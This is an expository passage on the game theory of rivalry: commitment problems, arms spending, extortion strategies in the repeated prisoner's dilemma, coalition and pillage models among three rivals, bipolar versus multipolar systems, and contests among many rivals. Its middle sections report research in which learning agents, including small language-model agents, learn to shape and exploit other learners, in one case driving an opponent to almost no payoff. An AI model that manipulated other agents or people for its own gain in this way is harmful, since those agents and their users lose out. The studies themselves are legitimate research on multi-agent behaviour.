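McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 people at a university laboratory. Pairs competed for 100 points per round. Each person spent 30 points on arms and chose to "split" or to "flip". If both split, each kept 20 points in that round and in every later one. If either flipped, a random draw picked a winner, who got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round. The loser lost 30 points and got nothing more. With these numbers, flipping yields more points on average than splitting if the chance of another round exceeds one third.

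The chance that play would continue was 0, ½ or ¾. People flipped much more often when play might continue than when it could not. As predicted, 39 of the 72 chose conflict more often at both positive chances than at zero. Raising the chance from ½ to ¾ made a clear difference in only one of the three sessions. Dal Bó had used the same three chances in the prisoner's dilemma and found that people cooperated more when play was more likely to continue. The opposite results fit the theory, because only the flip removed the other player's ability to respond.

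However, each person in the experiment chose only once per match, so nobody could build up trust, punish a flip or agree to spend less on arms. The results show that people will accept a risky fight to gain a lasting advantage, but not whether they would still fight if they had those alternatives.

As an example from outside the laboratory, McBride and Skaperdas point to the First World War, which continued long after trench warfare had shown both sides that neither would win quickly. Civil wars last more than seven years on average, which should be long enough for each side to correct mistaken beliefs about the other's strength. The hope of lasting dominance would explain why such wars continue. These cases fit the model, but nobody has measured how patient the leaders were, so other explanations remain possible. The same reasoning applies to lawsuits, since a court victory can secure a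 property right for years, while an out-of-court settlement may encourage another claim.

### Why a better bargain fails

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states fail to reach a bargain that would spare them the costs of fighting. One answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because someone will later gain by breaking it. McBride and Skaperdas credit Fearon with first discussing how this could lead to war for a lasting advantage, and list Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) among the models that make the argument explicit.

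The two rivals with a prize of 100 have a commitment problem over arms. A shift in power can cause another commitment problem, even if arms cost nothing. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose again that war cuts the first period's prize to 40 and gives the winner everything afterwards, so the total value at stake in a war is 940. Side A would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 40% chance from next period on.

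Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 940 = 752 to A. If A waits, B will be able to demand at least 0.6 × 940 = 564 of a prize then worth 1,000. That leaves A with at most 436, which is worth about 392 today. Even if B gives A all of today's 100, A gets only about 492 by waiting, so it attacks.

Both sides would gain from a permanent split that gave A 78 per period and B 22. A would get 780 instead of the 752 it can expect from a war today, and B would get 220 instead of 188. But B could get 564 by fighting next period, so A can't rely on its promise to keep accepting 22. This problem arises even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

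The remedy depends on the source of the problem. A would keep the peace if B could pay it 360 at once, perhaps by borrowing or by giving up territory. An advance payment would not help the rivals with costly arms, since it would not reduce their spending on arms. They need a way to verify and enforce disarmament.

### How deterrence can wear peace down

So far spending on arms has been fixed, but patience can raise it. When McBride and Skaperdas let their rivals choose how much to arm, each side's spending rises in proportion to the value of everything victory would bring, now and later. If war destroys half of the current prize, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles that value, and therefore the spending. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, had already found that rivals can waste more when they value the future more. In their model,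 waste also rises with decisiveness, the rivals' initial resources and how fast those resources can grow.

More arming in turn makes peace less attractive. Suppose the rivals in the worked case have γ = 0.55, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so they settle. Each then raises its spending on arms from 20 to 25 to be safer. Settlement now leaves each with 25 instead of 30, and the threshold falls to 60/110, or about 0.545. Since γ is now above the threshold, they prefer war, although neither has become greedier or more suspicious.

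Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, builds a theory of military competition on this kind of feedback. States arm to deter attack, to take territory and to get their way in other disputes. They can agree to limit their arms, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows, because each must still prefer the agreement to attacking. A state that arms to deter another gets less value from the status quo, which gives the other more reason to fear an attack and to arm as well. In Fearon's model, this wasteful arming does not depend on uncertainty about other states' aims. It does in the usual account of the security dilemma, where states that would be content with what they have arm because they cannot be sure that others are content too.

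### Extortion

An agent can also use the prospect of future rounds to control a rival without removing it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unequal division of the gains just by following a fixed rule for responding to the last round. They use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and call restraint "cooperation" and seizure "defection".

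The extortioner cooperates with probability p₁ after a round in which both cooperated, p₂ after she cooperated and he defected, p₃ after she defected and he cooperated, and p₄ after both defected. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these ways over a long game. She cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. That share must also equal p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, since almost every round follows another. Subtracting one from the other gives

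(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

Her opponent can change the shares, but he cannot make this equation false. She can therefore choose her probabilities to turn it into a statement about their scores. To gain three times as much as he does above the 1 that each gets from mutual defection, she makes each coefficient in the equation proportional to

(her payoff − 1) − 3 × (his payoff − 1)

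| Last round | Her payoff − 1 | His payoff − 1 | Difference, with his tripled | Her chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scale factor of 1/26 is one of many that keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. With these probabilities, the equation becomes

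her average − 1 = 3 × (his average − 1)

whatever he does. If he always defects, both end up with 1. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the averages are about 3.73 for her and 1.91 for him. Full cooperation is his best response, although every improvement in his score raises hers by three times as much. Press and Dyson also prove that remembering more of the past does not help him escape.

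She can gain only so much by demanding a larger share. At an extortion factor of 10, she would get about 4.1 and he would get 1.3. As the factor rises further, her best possible score approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, which leaves him almost no reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 gives a fair division, and one strategy with that factor is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

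The same method also lets a player fix her opponent's average payoff. Suppose she cooperates with probability 80% after mutual cooperation, 40% after a round in which only one of them cooperated, and 20% after mutual defection. Her opponent then averages exactly 2, however he plays. Press and Dyson show that she can fix his average anywhere from 1 to 3, but cannot fix her own.

Extortion works best on an opponent who adjusts his own play to raise his score and treats the extortioner's strategy as fixed. In simulations with a factor of 5, such opponents always came to give the extortioner her maximum score, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this must happen. An opponent who realises that she might change her strategy can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. At a factor of 3, his refusal lowers his score by 0.91 per round and hers by 2.73. Her advantage, like that of the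 driver who tears off his steering wheel, depends on convincing her opponent that she will not adapt.

If both players use extortion with a factor of 3, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so each player gets 1. This is a serious weakness in a large population where extortioners often meet one another. A lone cooperator among them would average 1.91 while the extortioners got 1 from each other, so natural selection would favour the cooperator. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, find that strategies of this kind are evolutionarily unstable. An extortioner that could recognise its own kind would have an advantage, but Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

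### Shaping how others learn

An extortioner's strategy is fixed, but an agent can gain more by changing its strategy as its opponent learns. It rewards the opponent's early steps towards cooperation and then gives less in return. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It matters for learning agents because most treat other agents as part of a fixed environment, much like the opponents Press and Dyson had in mind.

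Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine how two agents play, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's expected payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the learning step that the second agent is about to take. That step depends on θ₁, so the first agent can influence it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when pairs of LOLA agents discovered tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where independent learners had kept defecting.

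LOLA needs a model of how its opponent learns, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, removes both limits by treating learning as a longer game in which each move is a choice of strategy for a whole episode of play. After each episode, the opponents update their strategies. The M-FOS agent learns by trial and error which sequence of strategies earns the most reward over many updates, so it can accept a loss in one episode if what the opponents learn from that episode raises its later reward.

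Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a system called DUOS to discover its own rule for changing strategy. Once trained, it needs only its own payoffs and its record of play, not the opponent's settings or payoffs. They tested it in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against an ordinary learner, both sides cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the end, the ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

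To check that DUOS was shaping its opponent, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the first match. The ordinary learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how DUOS changed over time. DUOS also had the highest average score in their prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it lost six of its eight head-to-head contests. A self-interested agent should accept those losses, because it gains more from drawing at 3 each than from winning 2.1 to 1.3.

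Shaping has its own dangers. In Chicken, M-FOS and a related system, SHAPER, had learned never to swerve. DUOS did not swerve either, so they mostly crashed. In a more complex game played on a grid, DUOS learned no shaping and behaved like an ordinary learner.

### What happens when two shapers meet

Two fixed extortioners get 1 each, but two extortioners that keep learning can do better. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, traced how this happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They first trained agents against many randomly chosen strategies, which taught them to work out what kind of opponent they faced and adapt to it within a single game. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. When the researchers then trained two such extortioners against each other, each pushed the other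 into cooperating more.

Agents trained from the start against a mixture of other learners and random strategies also ended up cooperating. When Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, or told the agents who they were facing, the agents went back to defecting against each other. Cooperation therefore depended on the agents having to adapt, because an agent can only shape the behavior of others that adapt.

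DUOS also cooperates with copies of itself, in 93.4% of rounds, but this is weaker evidence about self-interest. When Lee and colleagues trained it against copies, they credited each copy with the average of both payoffs, so the training rewarded cooperation between copies. In the work by Weis and colleagues, each agent learned only from its own payoff.

### Shaping among language models

Large language models acting as agents can also shape one another. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on repeated games of 20 rounds. In each pair, one agent was an ordinary learner that updated after every game. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so it could learn how its play affected the other agent's learning.

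| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma differ from 5, 3, 1 and 0, so its scores are not comparable with those of Press and Dyson. But the opponent scored only 0.10, when it could have secured 1 by always defecting. A victim who responds well to a fixed extortioner never does worse than it would by always defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The result is not a Nash equilibrium, so an analyst who solved only for equilibria would not have predicted it. The scores come from games played after training had ended,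 so it is also unclear how long the result would last.

A self-interested shaper need not harm anyone. In the stag hunt, most pairs of ordinary learners settled on the worse equilibrium, while the shaper led its partner to the better one and both gained. Giving an ordinary learner a fuller record of the game did not have the same effect as training it to shape.

Developers can train LLM agents to resist exploitation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in three games, although the models were initially inclined to cooperate. The greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, when it ran with low reasoning effort. Piche and colleagues then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which makes the learner more likely to take actions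 that help the other agent if recent play has gone better than expected for the learner, and less likely if it has gone worse. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperators and punished greedy agents. A new agent trained against a fixed copy of one of them learned to cooperate with it rather than exploit it. The method requires the other agent's payoffs during training, but not afterwards.

Larger models are not always safer from shaping. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), language models played a hider-and-seeker game against an opponent that models how others learn. In the Qwen2.5 family, an older set of open models, the 3-billion-parameter version scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-parameter version did worse in both roles, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. Asking models to reason for longer did not consistently improve results either.

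## Analysing three to a handful of rivals

When there are only two agents, each one's only possible partner is its rival. With three or more, two agents can ally against another. An ally can turn on its partner once their common enemy is gone, and an agent can stay out of a fight and deal with whoever survives it. Whether an agent with 30% of the total strength is safe therefore depends on how its rivals share the other 70% and what they expect of each other.

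Suppose three agents have strengths of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37 and share a prize worth 1. While they are at peace, each receives a share equal to its strength. Economists and political scientists have built several models of such a trio, and peace can last in some of these models but not in others.

### When the stronger side always wins

In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of a junta whose members can remove one another from power. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes the model's rules and then changes two of them. In the original model, members form coalitions by mutual agreement. A coalition stronger than everyone outside it always eliminates the outsiders and loses nothing by doing so. The survivors keep their strengths, share the prize in proportion to those strengths, and may then form new coalitions against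 each other. No member can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally later.

The model is easiest to solve by starting with the smallest groups. Two agents of unequal strength cannot share power, because the stronger eliminates the weaker. Among three, an agent with more than half the total strength eliminates the other two. If nobody has that much, any two can eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two would then be eliminated by the stronger. So in the example, the weakest agent refuses to join either of the others, and the middle agent refuses to join the strongest. Every possible pair includes someone who refuses, so all three keep their shares.

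Distrust between the two stronger agents keeps the peace here. If they could bind themselves to share power permanently, they would eliminate the weakest and raise their shares to 0.47 and 0.53. Hobbes wanted covenants to be enforced by force, but enforcing only this one would lead to the destruction of the third agent. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, similarly finds, using a different model, that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system of states less stable.

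Peace also breaks down when there is an exact tie in strength. With strengths of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the two weaker agents can eliminate the strongest without fearing each other, because they are equally strong. Each then expects half of the prize instead of 0.30 of it.

A larger group is stable if no smaller group within it could defeat the rest and then be stable itself. Polborn and Polborn give the example of four agents with strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The strongest cannot win alone, because the others add up to 21. It could win with one or two allies, but nobody will help it because it would outweigh them afterwards, since even 11 and 7 make only 18. The other three could defeat it by 21 to 20, but the agent with 11 would then outweigh the remaining 7 and 3, so those two refuse and all four survive.

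A small change in the numbers changes this outcome. If the weakest agent had 5 instead of 3, the three smaller agents would have 23 together against the strongest agent's 20, and the agent with 11 could no longer overpower its two allies, who would have 12 together. The three could therefore trust each other, and they would eliminate the strongest.

Being stronger can therefore leave an agent worse off. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension by Fan (2019) in which agents may destroy some of their own power to become credible allies. Suppose the agent with 20 sees the attack coming and cuts its strength to 10, so that the four have 10, 11, 7 and 5. Several coalitions of three could now win and then hold together. The agents with 7 and 5 get the largest shares if their third partner is as weak as possible, so they choose the agent with 10 and eliminate the one with 11. The agent that halved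 its strength gets 10/22 of the prize, or 45%, instead of nothing.

### When attackers can take only part

States often lose territory without disappearing, and the winners grow stronger from what they take. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders want more resources but temper that desire with concern for survival. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, a later paper by Niou and Ordeshook, presents a model with no outside mechanism to enforce agreements. In it, resources can be divided in any way and determine who wins, and stability requires one agent to hold exactly half of them.

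Suppose that, in the example, the middle agent and the strongest threaten the weakest. The weakest can immediately hand 0.13 to the strongest, which leaves the three with 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. The strongest cannot win alone, because the other two together match it. The middle agent will not help it either, since an agent with more than half could go on to take everything. The weakest therefore keeps its independence.

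Wagner credits this argument to Robert Powell and Emerson Niou, but accepts it only if the middle agent has no chance to respond before the transfer is complete. In his own model states can respond, and the victim and the middle agent would join forces against the strongest agent if it tried to profit from the offer. He concludes more generally that victims keep their independence partly because attackers cannot stop their allies from taking too much of the spoils. He suggests that the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

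In James Jordan's pillage games, wealth is the only source of power. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) lets any coalition with more than half of the wealth take everything. The exact rule, given in *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023), is that a new division of wealth can replace an old one if the agents who would gain are more powerful, under the old division, than the agents who would lose. Agents whose wealth would not change take no part.

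A set of divisions is stable if no division in it can replace another and every division outside it can be replaced by one inside. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) shows that the divisions in a stable set are also the ones farsighted agents would leave alone. With three agents, the set contains only three kinds of division: one agent has everything, two agents have half each, or one has half and the others have a quarter each.

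Only the last kind leaves all three with something. An agent with more than half takes everything. If the richest agent has less than half, the other two can rob it and end up with half each. If the richest has exactly half, it is safe from the other two but cannot beat them together. It could rob one of them if the other stood aside, but the one standing aside would be robbed next, so it has reason to help the victim. The two smaller agents must also be equal. If they had 0.30 and 0.20, the one with 0.30 could rob the other while the richest stayed out, leaving the robber and the richest with half each.

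This is why strengths of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37 are stable in the junta model but not in Jordan's. In Jordan's model, the middle and strongest agents can take the weakest agent's 0.30 and split it 0.17 to 0.13, so that each ends up with 0.50 and neither can betray the other. In the junta model, they would still have strengths of 0.33 and 0.37 after winning. An analyst should therefore ask whether allies can divide the spoils so that they end up equally strong.

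It also matters whether agents can stay out of a conflict. Niou and Ordeshook put every agent on one side or the other, so a split of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50 is safe in their model. In a pillage game, the middle agent would take the weakest agent's 0.17 while the strongest stayed out.

With more agents, Jordan's stable set also includes equal division among four, eight or any other power of two. But these exact predictions are fragile. Kerber and colleagues consider three agents with a total wealth of 1 and give one of them some built-in strength, which is added to its wealth to determine its power. If this strength is above 0 but below ⅓, no stable set exists, so the theory gives no prediction. At 0.4 a stable set exists again, and the division that leaves everyone with something gives the favoured agent 0.30 and the others 0.35 each. The favoured agent then has less than a third of the wealth,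 but its power of 0.70 equals that of the other two combined.

### When luck affects the outcome

Polborn and Polborn return to the junta but make its fights uncertain. Each side's chance of winning follows the ratio form of the contest success function, with combined strength in place of effort. When decisiveness, m, is very high, outcomes are nearly certain, as in the original model. They also let one agent attack another without first finding an ally, and the third can then join either side or stay out. Losers are gone for good, fighting destroys nothing, and nobody can buy off an attacker.

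If two unequal agents remain, one of them always gains by attacking unless m is exactly 1. The one that gains is the stronger agent when m is above 1, because its chance of winning is then greater than its share in peace, and the weaker agent when m is below 1. The members of an alliance therefore know that they will fight each other if they win. In the original junta, this was enough to stop them from allying, but a weaker partner with a fair chance of winning the second fight may risk an alliance.

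At m = 2, the weakest agent (0.30) and the middle agent (0.33) together beat the strongest (0.37) 74% of the time. If they win, they fight each other, and the weakest wins 45% of the time. By attacking, the weakest expects 0.744 × 0.452 = 0.34 and the middle agent expects 0.41. Both expect more than they have in peace, so they attack. The strongest agent's expectation falls from 0.37 to 0.26.

At m = 20, the alliance is almost certain to defeat the strongest agent, but the weakest would then have only a 13% chance against the middle agent. The weakest agent expects a payoff of 0.13 from joining, so it refuses. It is willing to join only while m is below about 8.7.

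That refusal does not prevent a fight, because the middle agent can attack the strongest without help. The weakest can then only join the fight or wait for the winner. The table shows what each agent expects.

| m | Weakest, if it joins | Weakest, if it stays out | Middle agent, if the weakest joins | Middle agent, if the weakest stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
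| 4 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

At m = 20, if the weakest agent stays out, it will almost certainly face the strongest and lose. Its prospects are also poor if it joins the middle agent, but they are better, so it joins. The middle agent foresees this and attacks the strongest, which raises its own expectation from 0.33 to 0.87. At m = 2, the weakest does best by letting the other two fight, so it would not join the same attack. The middle agent therefore needs an agreement with it before attacking.

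At m = 20, the weakest agent has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to stay out of a fight, the middle agent would expect only 0.08 from attacking and so would not attack anyone. But once a fight has begun, the weakest agent would lose 0.10 by staying out, so nobody believes its promise to do so.

### Balancing and the rarity of stable sharing

Balancing means joining or arming against the strongest agent to stop it from dominating. In this model it follows from self-interest when m is above 1, because combined strength then counts for more than the same strengths used separately. At m = 2, the weakest and middle agents would beat the strongest 74% of the time if they fought together, whereas one of them would win 59% of the time in a three-way battle. Polborn and Polborn prove that two agents under attack from the third will always unite, and that a strongest agent with less than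 half of the total strength never wants to fight both. They also prove that an agent watching two others fight will either help the weaker side or stay out, because helping the stronger side would risk its life and make it more likely to face the stronger opponent at the end.

Balancing protects agents from the strongest one but doesn't make sharing stable. If three agents are nearly equal in strength, any two will gang up on the third. If they are less equal and m is high, the middle agent attacks and draws the weakest into the fight. If m is below 1, the weakest prefers a three-way battle to peace. For strengths of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, peace lasts only if m is exactly 1.

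Stable cases exist at low values of m above 1, mostly where the two weaker agents together are barely stronger than the strongest. At m = 1.2, strengths of 0.23, 0.28 and 0.49 are stable because no agent would gain by attacking. The weakest would get slightly less than 0.23 by joining the middle agent, the middle agent would get 0.27 by joining the strongest, and the strongest would get 0.47 by attacking alone.

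Polborn and Polborn report that stable cases are rare at every m and practically disappear above m = 20. They may be even rarer than reported, because one of the paper's stable examples, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 at m = 2.2, seems to conflict with its own rules. If the strongest agent attacks the middle one, the weakest expects 0.035 by staying out and 0.023 by joining the defence, so it stays out. The strongest then wins the first fight 62% of the time and the second 97% of the time, so it expects 0.60 from attacking, more than the 0.50 it has in peace.

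Their test is also more likely to find peace stable because it assumes that an agent who turns down an alliance is sure to be left alone. They prove that changing the order of moves would not make peace stable in any more cases, as long as every agent still gets a chance to start a conflict.

Destructive war discourages attacks between two agents, but with three it can encourage them. Suppose that each fight destroys a share of the prize equal to the weaker side's chance of winning, so that even fights are the most destructive. At m = 10, the weakest agent refused an open alliance when fighting destroyed nothing, because it expected only 0.28. Now a fight between the two victors would destroy 28% of what is left, which is just enough to make the middle agent prefer sharing. The weakest no longer fears betrayal, expects 0.47 and joins the attack. An analyst therefore also has to work out which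 later wars the destruction would prevent.

Polborn and Polborn's most-used historical case is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on these three. In the original junta model, nobody joins a coalition that will later eliminate them, so such a sequence never occurs. If luck matters, joining such a coalition can be a reasonable gamble. But Stalin's allies may have just misjudged him, and Polborn and Polborn remark that few observers in 1924 would have named him as the most powerful member.

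The end of the Second Roman Triumvirate illustrates the choice to stay out. Mark Antony stood by in 36 BC while Octavian removed Lepidus, the weakest of the three, and Octavian then defeated Antony.

### Three-way duels

Game theorists also study three-way duels, sometimes called truels, in which the agents take turns shooting. Each has a known chance of hitting and decides whom to aim at, if anyone. Polborn and Polborn note that peace is relatively stable in these models if all three are good shots, because an agent that kills one opponent becomes the remaining opponent's target.

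Suppose three equally accurate shooters split a prize evenly as long as they all live. A shooter who kills one opponent faces a duel in which the other shoots first. If every shot hits with probability h, the shooter survives that duel with probability (1 − h)/(2 − h), which is 9% at h = 0.9 and 41% at h = 0.3. Peace is worth a third of the prize, so if the others are holding their fire, a shooter gains by firing only when h is below ½.

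Accurate weapons therefore protect the peace in a truel, while high decisiveness undermines it in the junta. This is because a shooter who eliminates one rival has used its turn and must wait for the other to shoot. In the junta, two allies who have just won a battle face only each other, and the stronger can attack at once.

Truels also show how weakness can protect an agent that stays out. Suppose three agents with hit rates of ⅓, ⅔ and 1 take turns shooting in that order until one is left. The worst shot should deliberately miss on its first turn. The other two then aim at each other, and the worst shot fires first at the survivor. The worst shot wins 40% of the time, the second agent 38% and the perfect shot 22%. If the worst shot aimed at the perfect shot on its first turn, its chance of winning would fall to 31%, because after a hit the second agent would shoot at it next.

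### Two great powers or several

Political scientists have long argued about whether peace is safer with two great powers (a bipolar system) or with several (a multipolar one). In 1964 most of the classical literature favoured several. Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected war to become less frequent and less intense as a system moved beyond two powers. They reasoned that more powers have more opportunities to deal with one another, and that their alliances are more likely to overlap, so that opponents on one question are partners on another.

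Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argues that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Like other defensive realists, he expects states to balance against any state that grows too strong. But among several powers, nobody can be sure who will do the balancing. Each may hope that another will deal with the threat, and an aggressor may hope that its opponents will not unite. With only two powers, each knows who threatens it and that it must respond itself.

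Alliances also work differently when a state's security depends on its allies. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary as an ally, so when Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. In 1956 the United States refused to back Britain and France over Suez, and even put financial pressure on Britain, because its security did not depend on theirs. Waltz describes informally the move in which the middle agent drags the weakest into a fight, and Polborn and Polborn suggest a similar reading of the First World War.

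Waltz concedes that two powers tend to overreact. He considers this less dangerous than the miscalculation he expects among several powers, because overreaction usually leads only to spending on unnecessary arms or, at worst, to limited wars. His conclusion therefore depends on leaders making mistakes. The coalition models cannot test that conclusion because they assume that all agents know each other's strengths and reason correctly.

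In *Back to the Future* (1990), Mearsheimer used a similar argument to predict that Europe would become less stable after the Cold War. Two powers form one pair that could go to war, while five form ten. He also argued that inequalities of strength are more common among several powers, and that their leaders are more likely to misjudge one another. Deutsch and Singer start from the same ten pairs but reach the opposite conclusion, because they see each pair as a chance to cooperate as well as to fight. Which view is right depends on whether the powers are competing for a single prize or have many separate interests.

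In the junta model, two is the worst number of agents, since the stronger one always attacks. This result depends on the assumption that war destroys nothing. Suppose two powers hold 55% and 45% of the total. At m = 2, the stronger wins 60% of the time, so it prefers peace if war would destroy more than about 8% of the prize. Even if it were certain to win, it would prefer peace if war would destroy more than 45%.

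Nuclear war would destroy far more than that. Waltz doubts that the number of powers alone explains the long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, and gives nuclear weapons as the other main cause. Nuclear weapons also limit the demand for power, because a state that can retaliate after any attack gains no security from more warheads. Since the Cold War is a single case in which both possible causes were present, it cannot show how two powers without nuclear weapons would have behaved.

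Wagner finds that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, and that in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. He distinguishes stability from peace, and finds that some distributions of power produce both. The more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal. This agrees with Jordan's split into one half and two quarters and with the few stable cases in Polborn and Polborn's model, and it contradicts the common idea that a balance of power requires equal powers. Waltz asks how likely a great war is, so he and Wagner can both be right.

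In a later article, *What was bipolarity?*, Wagner (1993) argued that nobody had ever clearly stated what separates a bipolar system from a multipolar one. He thought the Cold War was distinctive because the Soviet Union came close to dominating Eurasia in peacetime, not because two states were stronger than the rest. If so, the number of great powers was the wrong variable to study.

The dispute still affects policy. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* questions the belief that a two-sided contest with China offers the United States its best chance of success, and argues that a world of several powers would give it more choices. This claim concerns one country's interests, and it could be true even if such a world had more wars.

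According to the magazine India's World, Mearsheimer expects China, Russia and the United States to remain the three great powers for the next fifty years. He regards the alignment of China and Russia against the United States as an anomaly caused by NATO's expansion. Otherwise, he thinks, Russia and the United States would have strong reasons to balance against China together. But if the United States is the strongest of the three, Polborn and Polborn's model would predict an alliance of the two weaker powers against it. Before applying any of these models, an analyst has to decide how to measure strength and whether a distant rival's strength should count as much as a neighbour's.

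## Raising the number of rivals from a few to many

With three or four rivals, the outcome depends on who might join whom, but with a hundred, an alliance between any two changes little. The analyst can instead ask whether adding rivals weakens each one and, if so, who gains. Who gains depends on whether anyone enforces property rights and promises. If someone does, what the rivals lose goes to the people they trade with, while under anarchy the rivals may spend most of it fighting each other.

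### Markets with secure property

In 1838, Antoine Augustin Cournot published what is now the standard model of competition among a given number of sellers. Suppose n sellers offer the same good, which costs nothing to produce, and each decides how much to bring to market. If they bring Q units in total, each unit sells for P = 100 − Q.

A seller who offers q units earns q × P. One more unit brings in P but lowers the price of the seller's other units by 1 each, which costs q. The seller therefore stops when q = P. Since every seller does the same, Q = nP, and substituting this into P = 100 − Q gives

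P = 100 / (n + 1)

A single seller charges 50, two charge 33, ten charge 9 and a hundred charge about 1. The sellers' combined profit falls from 2,500 with one seller to 98 with a hundred. The buyers' gain, what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, rises from 1,250 to about 4,900. Competition helps the buyers even though no seller wants to help them. But this works only if sellers cannot burn down each other's warehouses and buyers cannot take the goods without paying.

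Bargaining power also shrinks in large markets where people negotiate instead of choosing quantities. Francis Edgeworth made this argument in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). If one farmer with wheat meets one winemaker, many different bargains leave both better off than no trade, and the tougher bargainer can take most of the gain. With a thousand identical farmers and a thousand identical winemakers, everyone else can trade without a farmer who demands more than the going price. Each winemaker then gets about 0.1% less wheat but keeps the wine they would have traded for it. The others lose almost nothing by leaving the farmer out, so the farmer cannot get much more than the going price.

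Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a general version in 1963. They considered divisions of goods that no group of traders could improve on by leaving with their own goods and trading among themselves. Under standard assumptions about tastes, as the number of traders of every type grows, the only such divisions left are the ones that would result from trading at market prices. Every type has to grow in number because, for example, the owner of the only well keeps some power over even a thousand buyers. The traders must also be free to leave with their goods, but under anarchy a stronger agent can stop them.

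### Contests over a common pool

Now remove enforcement and let n rivals fight over a prize worth 100. With decisiveness m = 1, each rival's chance of winning is its own effort g divided by the total effort G. Its expected payoff is 100g/G − g. An extra unit of effort raises this payoff as long as

100 × (G − g) / G² > 1

In equilibrium the two sides are equal. All rivals make the same effort, so G = ng and

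G = 100 × (n − 1)/n

Each rival therefore spends 100(n − 1)/n² and wins 100/n on average, for a net gain of 100/n². The table compares this contest with the Cournot market.

| Rivals | Market price | Gains from trade, out of 5,000 | Total effort in the contest | Each contestant's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 4,444 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 4,688 | 67 | 11 |
| 10 | 9 | 4,959 | 90 | 1 |
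| 100 | 1 | almost 5,000 | 99 | 0.01 |

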